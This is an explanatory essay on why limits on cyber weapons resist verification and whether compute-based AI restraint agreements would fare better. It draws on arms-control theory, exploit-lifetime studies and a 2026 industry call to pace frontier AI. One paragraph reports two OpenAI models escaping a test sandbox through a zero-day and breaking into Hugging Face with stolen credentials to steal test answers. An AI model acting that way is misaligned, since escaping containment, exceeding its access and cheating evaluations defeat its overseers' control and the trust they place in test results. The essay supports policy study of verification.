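# Secrecy, perishability and copying: why cyber weapons resist verification, and whether frontier AI does too

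## What would a verifiable AI restraint agreement have to show?

A restraint agreement is a deal in which rivals limit what they build, hold or do with a technology. States have concluded many for nuclear weapons and missiles, and under several they have sent inspectors to check on one another. No agreement limits cyber weapons in a way that the parties can check. The usual explanation is that owners keep these weapons secret, that the weapons lose value once someone reveals them, and that copying them costs almost nothing. Companies and governments now argue about restraint for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which are also software. How far the comparison with cyber weapons holds depends on what an agreement would limit and what the parties would need to see.

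### Kinds of limit, and what checking them involves

A limit on possession caps or bans what a party holds. New START, the last big nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A limit on development restricts the work of making something. A 1963 treaty, for example, banned nuclear test explosions in the air, in space and under water. A limit on transfer, such as an export control, restricts who may receive something. A limit on use forbids certain uses of a weapon without restricting the stockpile, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did for chemical weapons in war.

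An inspector has to look in different places to check each of these limits. A forbidden use normally leaves a victim, although the victim of a cyber attack may struggle to prove who carried it out. To detect forbidden possession, the inspector has to look inside the other side's stores, because there is no victim. Development is easier to see when the work needs a large plant than when it needs only a laptop.

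Verification is how each party judges whether the others are complying. Instruments and inspections supply evidence, and governments then decide how much remaining doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to settle the doubtful cases, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The two figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

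### The request of July 2026

The question became practical for AI on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, but they ask the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development.

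The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders. Others are OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the public list on launch day and counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August.

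The signers are impressively senior, but they make up a small share of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts them at about 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with nearly 10% at Anthropic and about 2% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the wording plays down the danger. His complaint doesn't undermine the request, since people who disagree about the size of the risk can still want the tools.

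The tools have to include verification because, by the signers' own account, a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the labs want government-backed guidance that can verify that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. It called the evaluators the key step for making any commitment verifiable.

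President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of industry leaders' calls for one (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A rule among American companies differs from an agreement between rival states, which have no common government that can compel them to allow inspections.

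"Pacing" also needs a definition before anyone can check it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction. Many of the concrete proposals are instead based on the computing power that goes into a model, because machines are easier to find and measure than capabilities.

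### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, or an exploit for such a vulnerability. The name refers to the zero days defenders have had to prepare.

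Nolan reports OpenAI's disclosure that, in the weeks before the July statement, two of its models broke out of a closed test environment. They found a zero-day, a previously unknown vulnerability, and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Stolen credentials are not an exploit in the sense above. An attacker with a valid password may need no flaw in the software, so a ban on exploits would leave some routes of attack open.

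### Some terms from AI

Training builds a model. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on its training material. The finished weights sit in files, and whoever has the files and suitable machines can run the model. Running it is called inference. Both take compute, meaning computing power, and engineers count the compute of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total for a run is a simple product:

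total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × fraction of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, peaks at about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of peak perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take them about 29 days.

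### Two model agreements

Two hypothetical agreements illustrate the problem. A grid-exploit ban would limit possession, forbidding each side to hold any exploits against the other's electricity grid. A training cap would limit development. Neither side could train a model above a set amount of compute unless it declared the run and let the other side monitor it.

The training cap follows a reference case that Daley sets out for the United States and China. Although this report calls it a cap, it allows anyone to train a larger model if they announce it first, so that each side has warning. Daley acknowledges that the agreement works only if both sides fear surprise more than they value concealment. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to notify its rival, and no monitoring technology can give it one.

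The level of the threshold is unsettled. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them, and only four specify a threshold. Their thresholds for outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Those for licensing or monitoring, which is closer to the training cap, range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP.

An inspector would have to establish four things under either agreement.

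| To establish | Grid-exploit ban | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | Which of the other side's tools would work against grid equipment | Which computing clusters exist and what each is running |
| How much | Whether the number of such tools is zero | Whether any undeclared run exceeds the threshold |
| That nothing is hidden | No copy on any server, laptop or contractor's disk | No secret run on a known cluster, and no secret cluster |
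| That warning comes in time | Discovery before an attack | Discovery before the run is complete |

The first row is already a problem for the grid-exploit ban. Control rooms use ordinary operating systems and network equipment alongside their specialised controllers, so an exploit for a common operating system may work against a power company as well as an office. A ban that covers such exploits would also restrict many of each side's general espionage tools, while one that excludes them would miss an obvious way in. The ban also has a second gap, because an agency that has found a flaw in a grid controller but has not yet written the exploit is still complying with the letter of the ban, and may need little time to break it. Finally, an inspector has to examine a tool to learn what it attacks, and doing so reveals the secret. This conflict between detection and disclosure has shaped arms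 control generally.

An inspector checking the training cap can at least start from large physical objects. Daley imagines national laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly run technical body would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site when the evidence looked wrong. The claims it checks could be modest. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives the example in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* of a claim that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training.

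Hidden activity is harder to rule out, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the problem into two tasks. The inspector must account for the use of every declared cluster, and must also rule out undeclared clusters large enough to matter, whether they stand alone or sit inside a data centre the inspector already knows about. Good records from declared machines help with the first task but not the second, which requires other evidence, such as chip inventories or satellite images.

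The compute threshold affects how long inspectors have to detect a training run. The cluster in the example above needs 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, while a cluster of 100,000 such chips needs about three at the same efficiency. The larger cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. A lower threshold therefore covers more models but can leave much less time to detect each run. Daley writes that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and so calls for evidence during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance.

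Daley's standard, which suits both cyber and AI agreements, is that each side should be able to detect cheating large enough to matter early enough to respond. This is more modest than requiring certain proof that a rival has no secret exploits or computing clusters, which nobody can provide.

### Opacity, perishability and replication

Each of the three properties of cyber weapons makes that standard harder to meet in a different way, and the history of a single exploit shows all three. The US National Security Agency held EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for years without telling Microsoft. Capability opacity is the difficulty outsiders have in knowing what a rival's tools or models can do, and in this case even Microsoft did not know about the exploit.

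A capability is perishable if it tends to lose its value once its owner reveals or uses it, or once someone else finds it. EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, stopped working on every machine that received the patch Microsoft issued in March 2017 after a warning from the agency. An agency that wants to keep such a tool therefore has a strong reason never to show it to an inspector.

Replication means making more working copies. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit held by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Before the end of June, attackers had built it into WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks that disabled computers in many countries. The NSA still had its own copy, so an inspector who counted the agency's exploits before and after the leak would have found the same number.

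## Why have states verified limits on missiles but not on cyber weapons?

Rivals could often save money by agreeing on a balance of forces instead of racing to build arms, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains this, because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. The difficulty is that inspectors may also learn about its weaknesses. A visit that confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also show how to attack the base.

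### Too little inspection, or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Let τ (tau) stand for the chance that the watching state detects secret arming in a given period. Wider access for inspectors raises τ, but it also gives the watching state information that it could use in a war or an arms race. An agreement that relies on inspectors is therefore possible only if

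least τ that deters cheating ≤ greatest τ that security allows

The left-hand side represents the need to see enough to catch a violation that matters (the detection constraint), and the right-hand side represents the need to protect secrets outside the agreement (the disclosure constraint).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deterring cheating requires at least a 60% chance of detection. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give up to a 75% chance, the two sides can agree on any level from 60% to 75%. If it can safely allow only 40%, no level of inspection works, because inspections within that limit are too weak to deter cheating, and inspections that give a 60% chance would reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state would expect this and refuse.

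The least τ depends on how tempting it is to cheat. For an agreement without inspectors, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and k is what the programme costs. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than if caught and punished. S is the value the agreement saves for the two sides together, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The right-hand side is the expected net gain from cheating for one period. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the programme succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and the other side detects it. The condition for an agreement with inspectors has the same form, with the payoffs adjusted for what the inspectors' information would be worth in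 a conflict.

States can sometimes verify a limit without inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships but provided for no inspections, because battleships took years to build, in plain view. In Iraq after 1991, by contrast, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the weapons without learning how to reach him. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign of guilt. After the 2003 invasion, it turned out that Iraq had no such weapons left.

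Better inspection methods can sometimes make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. The 1987 treaty gave American inspectors access to a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one. It let them use a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one.

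### Which technologies are hard to inspect

Coe and Vaynman remark in passing that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this into a general theory in *Dual Use Deception*. Nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, and they distinguish two features of this dual use.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Low distinguishability tightens the detection constraint, since a cheating state can pass off forbidden work as civilian. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, which depends partly on how cheap the technology is. High integration tightens the disclosure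 constraint, because inspections can expose more unrelated secrets, and a weakness that inspectors notice in one system may exist in many others.

Each feature can be high or low, which gives four cases:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles from 1970 (2 episodes) | Inspections are risky, but states need fewer of them. Warships, aircraft (16 episodes) |
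| **Low distinguishability** | States need close inspections and can tolerate them. Nuclear material (6 episodes) | States need close inspections and cannot tolerate them. Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology from 1970 (5 episodes) |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology with which states have armed themselves since the industrial revolution. They counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and arrived at 24 technologies. Several changed character over time, which is why the table has 29 episodes. They left out components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. Both would have scored low on distinguishability and high on integration, but states had shown little interest in limiting them, so counting them as failures of arms control would have flattered the theory. (A training cap would limit how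 states use exactly such machines.)

The pattern fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Biological weapons are the only ones in the bottom-right cell with a treaty, and that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has severe verification problems. But the test is less rigorous than it looks from the count. Vaynman and Volpe scored each feature by weighing its attributes case by case, without a fixed formula, and they also judged whether each outcome supported their theory. The individual histories are therefore stronger evidence than the count.

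### Missiles, reactors and satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile forces. American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space-launch sites were but could not easily separate the space programme from the missile programme, because the two used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore asked to inspect both space and missile sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence distinguished the two with little trouble. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a first agreement in 1972.

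In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman credit better reconnaissance satellites. With these, the Americans could count silos but not the missiles inside them, so the agreement limited launchers instead of missiles. The two accounts, which share an author, are compatible, because the change in Soviet practice assured the Americans that each silo they counted meant a weapon. But neither account isolates the effect of technology. Coe and Vaynman also note in the appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse it.

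Civilian nuclear technology is much harder to tell from its military counterpart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States nevertheless let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their reactors and enrichment plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, meaning that nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector learns little there about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal West Germany's nuclear industry secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe cite no record of officials seeing a risk to its other forces.

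The terms of an agreement can also limit what inspectors see. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that visits to the bases would have given the United States targets for a future war and that incomplete monitoring can still deter cheating.

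Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not work out how to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Satellites had also become part of ordinary military operations and commerce. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information gathered by inspectors could "create an unacceptable risk".

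The failed anti-satellite talks are the best evidence that Vaynman and Volpe offer, because the United States and the Soviet Union were reaching other arms agreements at the time. They signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979, as the first anti-satellite talks were stalling, and the intermediate-range missile treaty in 1987, as the last round began. General hostility between the two governments therefore can't explain why they failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

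### What an inspector of cyber weapons would need

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the bottom-right cell from 1969 onward, when the forerunner of the internet began operating. They define these weapons as software and techniques for getting into computers without permission, or for disrupting them. They rate distinguishability as low because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Nmap, a free program that maps the machines on a network, helps an intruder find a way in and an administrator close it. Companies also hire specialists to run penetration tests, which are attacks on the company's own systems to find flaws, and the testers need up-to-date exploits to do this properly. Vaynman and Volpe rate integration as high because this work has spread across finance, aerospace and other industries, in a market worth one to two billion dollars in 2021, and because governments use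 the same tools for both espionage and sabotage.

The record of negotiations on cyber weapons is thin. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996. Russia then repeatedly proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States opposed each one. The Budapest Convention of 2001 harmonised criminal law, and a 2015 understanding between the United States and China dealt with commercial spying. In 2021 all UN members endorsed non-binding norms for state behaviour, with no verification. Vaynman and Volpe rate this history as strong support for their theory. That rating is generous, because their entry on cyber weapons doesn't explain why the United States opposed the treaties. Officials in the anti-satellite talks wrote down that verification was the obstacle, but the cyber entry quotes no such document.

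The technical case can still hold without a diplomatic record, as the grid-exploit ban shows. The ban sets the limit at zero. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of none, because the first few hidden weapons change the balance far more when the other side has nothing. A single working exploit against a rival's grid could matter in the same way, and an agency that already employs skilled attackers could prepare one quickly. Both possibilities raise the minimum transparency (τ) that the ban needs.

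In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, then research fellows at the US Army's Cyber Institute, divide the inspector's job into two parts. The inspector has to establish how large a state's arsenal is, and then monitor it to make sure the state keeps complying.

A cyber arsenal is hard to size partly because a total would mean little. Many cyber weapons work only against one particular system, whereas a warhead can destroy almost any target. The grid-exploit ban removes the need to compare arsenals because it allows neither side any such exploits. But the inspector must then show that a country has none, and people can write malicious software almost anywhere. Borghard and Lonergan conclude that a government would have to open all of its networks to inspectors.

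In *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, Roguski (2021) reaches the same conclusion by examining the parts of a cyber weapon. These are a means of delivery (such as an infected email or USB stick), an exploit that gives access to the target system, and a payload that does the damage. Delivery methods are too varied and ordinary to ban. The exploit and the payload are code, which an inspector cannot check without learning the secret. Roguski argues that because a state can easily copy and move code, inspectors would need access to the entire government network, not just particular sites.

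Inspectors visited only the civilian plants in Iran, but limiting visits to known cyber units would be less effective. A centrifuge plant stays where it is, and every missile leaving the Soviet factory had to pass the sensor at the gate. An officer who expects a visit can move an exploit to another ministry's network, so a search of declared sites would catch only officers who were careless.

A search wide enough to find a hidden grid exploit would pass through networks that hold diplomatic messages, intelligence reports and hacking tools that the ban permits. At a power company, inspectors would find records of flaws that the company had not yet repaired, which is the information an attacker on the grid would want. Borghard and Lonergan add that such access might itself violate the agreement it was meant to enforce. Under this ban, an inspector who read a forbidden exploit and took notes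 would take home a copy of it.

Even inspectors with total access might not find hidden exploits. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would be certain to detect cheating. That certainty is plausible for missiles. But *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes hidden volumes, which are encrypted stores that look like empty disk space and that only someone with the right software and password can find and open. For exploits, the lowest τ that deters cheating may therefore be higher than any inspection can reach.

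The remaining option is to verify by spying, as states did under the first SALT agreement, when satellites made inspectors unnecessary. Borghard and Lonergan think spying cannot replace inspectors for cyber weapons. A satellite takes photographs from orbit, but a spy checking another state's computers has to break into them, and the victim cannot tell whether the intruder is verifying a treaty, stealing other secrets or preparing an attack. The victim may respond as if to an attack, which would undermine the stability the agreement was supposed to provide.

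### Could someone build the missing tools?

In *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018), the arms control scholar John Maurer replies that nuclear verification once looked as hopeless as cyber verification does now. In 1946 the United States thought cheating so hard to detect that it proposed an international authority to control or regulate uranium from the mine onwards. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and some observers concluded that arms control would never succeed.

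Governments then spent decades developing ways to verify limits. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed using networks of seismometers to detect suspicious events and sending inspectors only to those places, so that they would not have to search the whole Soviet Union. Early attempts at reconnaissance satellites produced useless pictures until the CIA found a way to drop film back to earth by parachute. Maurer stresses that governments also needed new organisations to run the instruments and interpret the results.

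The history of nuclear verification suggests that verification problems that seem permanent may not be. But it is a limited guide to exploits, because the instruments that solved the nuclear problem all detected something physical. An underground explosion shakes the ground even if the state that set it off doesn't cooperate, and a silo is visible from above. An exploit stored on a disk gives off no signal that could tell inspectors where to look.

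Reinhold and Reuter have looked for signals that computer systems give off. A facility's power supply and consumption, cooling, bandwidth, number of links to outside networks and staffing all indicate its size. Outsiders can observe much of this without reading any data, and it is hard to fake. In 2013 analysts at the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity, among other clues, to support their case that a Chinese army unit was behind attacks on American companies.

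Other signals show how people use the machines. Network equipment can log each message's source, destination, time and size without recording its contents. Logs can also reveal connections to services that conceal a user's identity. Filters can recognise many attempts to exploit known flaws by comparing traffic with public lists of those flaws. To stop the inspected state from editing its logs, Reinhold and Reuter suggest chaining the entries cryptographically, so that changing one invalidates all later ones. Much of this technology is already in everyday use for computer security.

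These measures would help with some agreements. Inspectors might be able to check a limit on the size of military cyber facilities by measuring power and bandwidth, although Reinhold and Reuter warn that a fixed limit on power would permit more computation as hardware improved. Traffic logs could help show that an attack came from a particular network. But none of the measures would find an exploit against an electricity grid that nobody had yet used. Filters based on known flaws miss zero-days, and attackers can disguise even familiar exploits. Inspectors could learn more by reading the contents of the traffic, but this would expose the sort of secrets that made inspection unacceptable. Power and cooling reveal almost nothing about a stock of exploits, but far more about a large AI training run.

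### How much of the failure is political?

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, a study by Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter based on a literature review and expert interviews, lists verification as one of several obstacles to a treaty. States have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, the tools have civilian uses, private companies make and own many of them, and they change faster than negotiators can work. Governments also lack the political will, since they are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them and do not want to give up an advantage. Helene Pleil, who summarised the findings in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, thinks controls on the technology will not work and that states should ban certain actions instead.

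Some of these obstacles depend on one another, and listing them does not show which would be enough on its own to prevent a treaty. A government has little reason to spend political effort on a ban it could never check. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about Cold War hawks in Washington, who might have accepted more treaties if closer inspections had been safe. Political will also affects what can be checked, since the seismometers and satellites Maurer describes exist because governments wanted them enough to pay for them.

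The fate of the missile treaties shows that technology is only part of the explanation. Missiles are as easy to count as they were in 1987, yet the intermediate-range treaty is gone. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia also suspended its part in the exchanges that made New START verifiable. Vaynman, whose work covers politics as well as technology, argues in her 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to agreements between adversaries, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

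The two explanations are hard to separate for cyber weapons because the major powers have never come close enough to a treaty for it to fail over verification. American opposition to the Russian proposals may have reflected doubts about verification, a wish to keep a lead, or both. The grid-exploit ban helps separate the explanations because it assumes political will. Two governments that sincerely wanted the ban would still have no way to find a hidden exploit without opening their networks to each other, and might miss it even then.

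## What does an exploit lose when it is revealed?

A government that intended to comply with a limit on exploits could show inspectors all the exploits it had, so they wouldn't have to search. The United States and Russia did something similar under New START when they exchanged data on their missiles and let inspectors count the warheads on some of them. The missiles worked just as well after these inspections, but an exploit might not, because an inspector who understands how it works also knows which flaw to fix.

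### From secret to patch

An exploit loses its value in steps, starting when someone other than the owner learns of the flaw. The owner may have shown the exploit to an inspector, a victim may have caught it in use and taken the code apart, or another researcher may have found the same flaw independently. Once the software's maker hears of the flaw, it can write and release a patch. The people who run the affected machines then have to install the patch, which may take longer than all the earlier steps. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a study in which about 30% of published flaws were still unpatched after a month.

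How fast the exploit loses value therefore depends on how quickly its targets update. An office laptop that updates itself may be safe within days, while a controller in an electricity substation may run the same software for years because its operator doesn't want to shut it down. But a government that has just seen an exploit aimed at its own grid has a strong reason to update it quickly.

In *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the US Air War College, Rogers (2010) argues that when a state reveals a cyber tool to a rival, the rival can detect and block it, which wastes the effort of developing it. The rival can also build the idea into its own tools, so Rogers thinks that monitoring a treaty on cyber weapons could itself set off an arms race.

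Suppose a treaty allowed each side ten exploits, and each side had exactly ten. A side that showed all ten to inspectors might soon have none that worked. A side that showed only three would keep the other seven, so the treaty would favor the side that hid more.

The grid-exploit ban is slightly different, since its limit is zero and the parties want the declared exploits to stop working. The loss is still a problem, because the side that declares first gives up its exploits before knowing whether the other will follow. A side that declared an exploit for a common operating system would also lose a spying tool.

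A vaguer declaration, such as a list of the products that the exploits attack, would reveal less but could still reveal too much, because a small hint can be enough to show others where to look. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write in *Taking Stock*, a study of how often people find the same flaw independently, that anyone who had followed two well-known researchers for a few months that year would have concluded that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look for flaws.

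### How long do exploits last?

The best evidence on the kind of exploits governments keep comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for nation-states, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since made each flaw public, and used the 127 exploits with good enough dates to estimate how long such secrets last.

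The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock in a typical year, and less than 1% in a typical 90-day period. Exploits that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

If exploits died at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13.5% of the stock every year, more than twice the 5.7% that Ablon and Bogart report. Part of the gap probably arises because they took a median over many one-year periods, which gives little weight to the years with the most discoveries.

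Ablon and Bogart also found that the group took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit. If an agency already knew of a suitable flaw, the grid-exploit ban would delay it by roughly that long.

Herr and colleagues used bug reports sent to software makers to collect 2,679 serious flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They then counted the flaws that at least two parties had reported independently.

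| Software | Serious flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the study, from July 2017, gave rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers. Some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw more than once, and others came from one person filing twice. The researchers checked the records by hand and removed these duplicates.

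Herr and colleagues differ most sharply from RAND on the first three months. They found that second finders had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws by then, compared with less than 1% in RAND's study. The two studies covered different flaws. People who report bugs to Google often use similar automated tools to hunt for rewards, and many of the flaws they find are easy to reach. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could use in operations, and may have searched elsewhere and by other methods.

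Each study also misses some discoveries. Few people report a flaw after the maker has patched it, so the bug reports cover only a short period. Records from that period can also be incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. RAND's method counts only flaws that became public, so it misses adversaries who find the same flaw and say nothing. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about this case, in which both agencies have a working exploit and neither knows about the other's.

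RAND's figures are probably the better guide to a government's arsenal, although they come from a small, secret collection that nobody else can check. Herr and colleagues say they can't make a strong claim about intelligence agencies' stocks from their own data. Their July version included a thought experiment that applied their rates to the NSA, but they later removed it.

Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyber weapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because they can do harm only for a short time. How long depends partly on the type of flaw, the access the attacker needs and the payload. At RAND, Ablon and Bogart found no link between an exploit's life and the type of flaw, the platform or the type of exploit. This does not necessarily contradict Smeets, because they warn that their sample may have been too small to show a link, and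 they measured only how long a flaw stayed secret. An attack can fail while the flaw is still secret, for example because the target has replaced the server through which the attacker meant to enter.

### When to use a weapon that may expire

Axelrod and Iliev ask when the owner of such a tool should use it. Each year the owner knows how much is at stake now but only the odds for later years. Using the tool brings a gain and may expose it. Waiting keeps it for a more important occasion, but in the meantime someone may find and fix the flaw. The owner therefore sets a threshold and uses the tool whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the tool, V, is then

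V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average stakes when they do. S is the chance that the tool still works a year later if the owner uses it now, and P is the same chance if the owner leaves it alone. Axelrod and Iliev call these stealth and persistence. The factor w, below 1, discounts the future. The equation adds the years in which the owner uses the tool to the years in which the owner waits, and V appears on both sides because a tool that survives is worth as much next year as it is now. Solving for V gives

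V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.2. For a threshold of 4, p is 1/2 and G is 5. If P is 0.9, then V = 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.315) ≈ 4.95. The table gives the results for every threshold.

| Lowest stakes at which the owner uses the tool | p | G | V when P = 0.9 | V when P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
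| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.39 | 1.68 |

An owner who expects an unused tool to stay secret should wait for stakes of at least 4, which occur in half of all years. If an unused tool has only an even chance of lasting the year, the owner should use it at stakes of 2 or more, which occur in five years out of six. Axelrod and Iliev's own tables use other values of S and show the same pattern. Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence, because an owner who expects a tool to survive use has less reason to save it.

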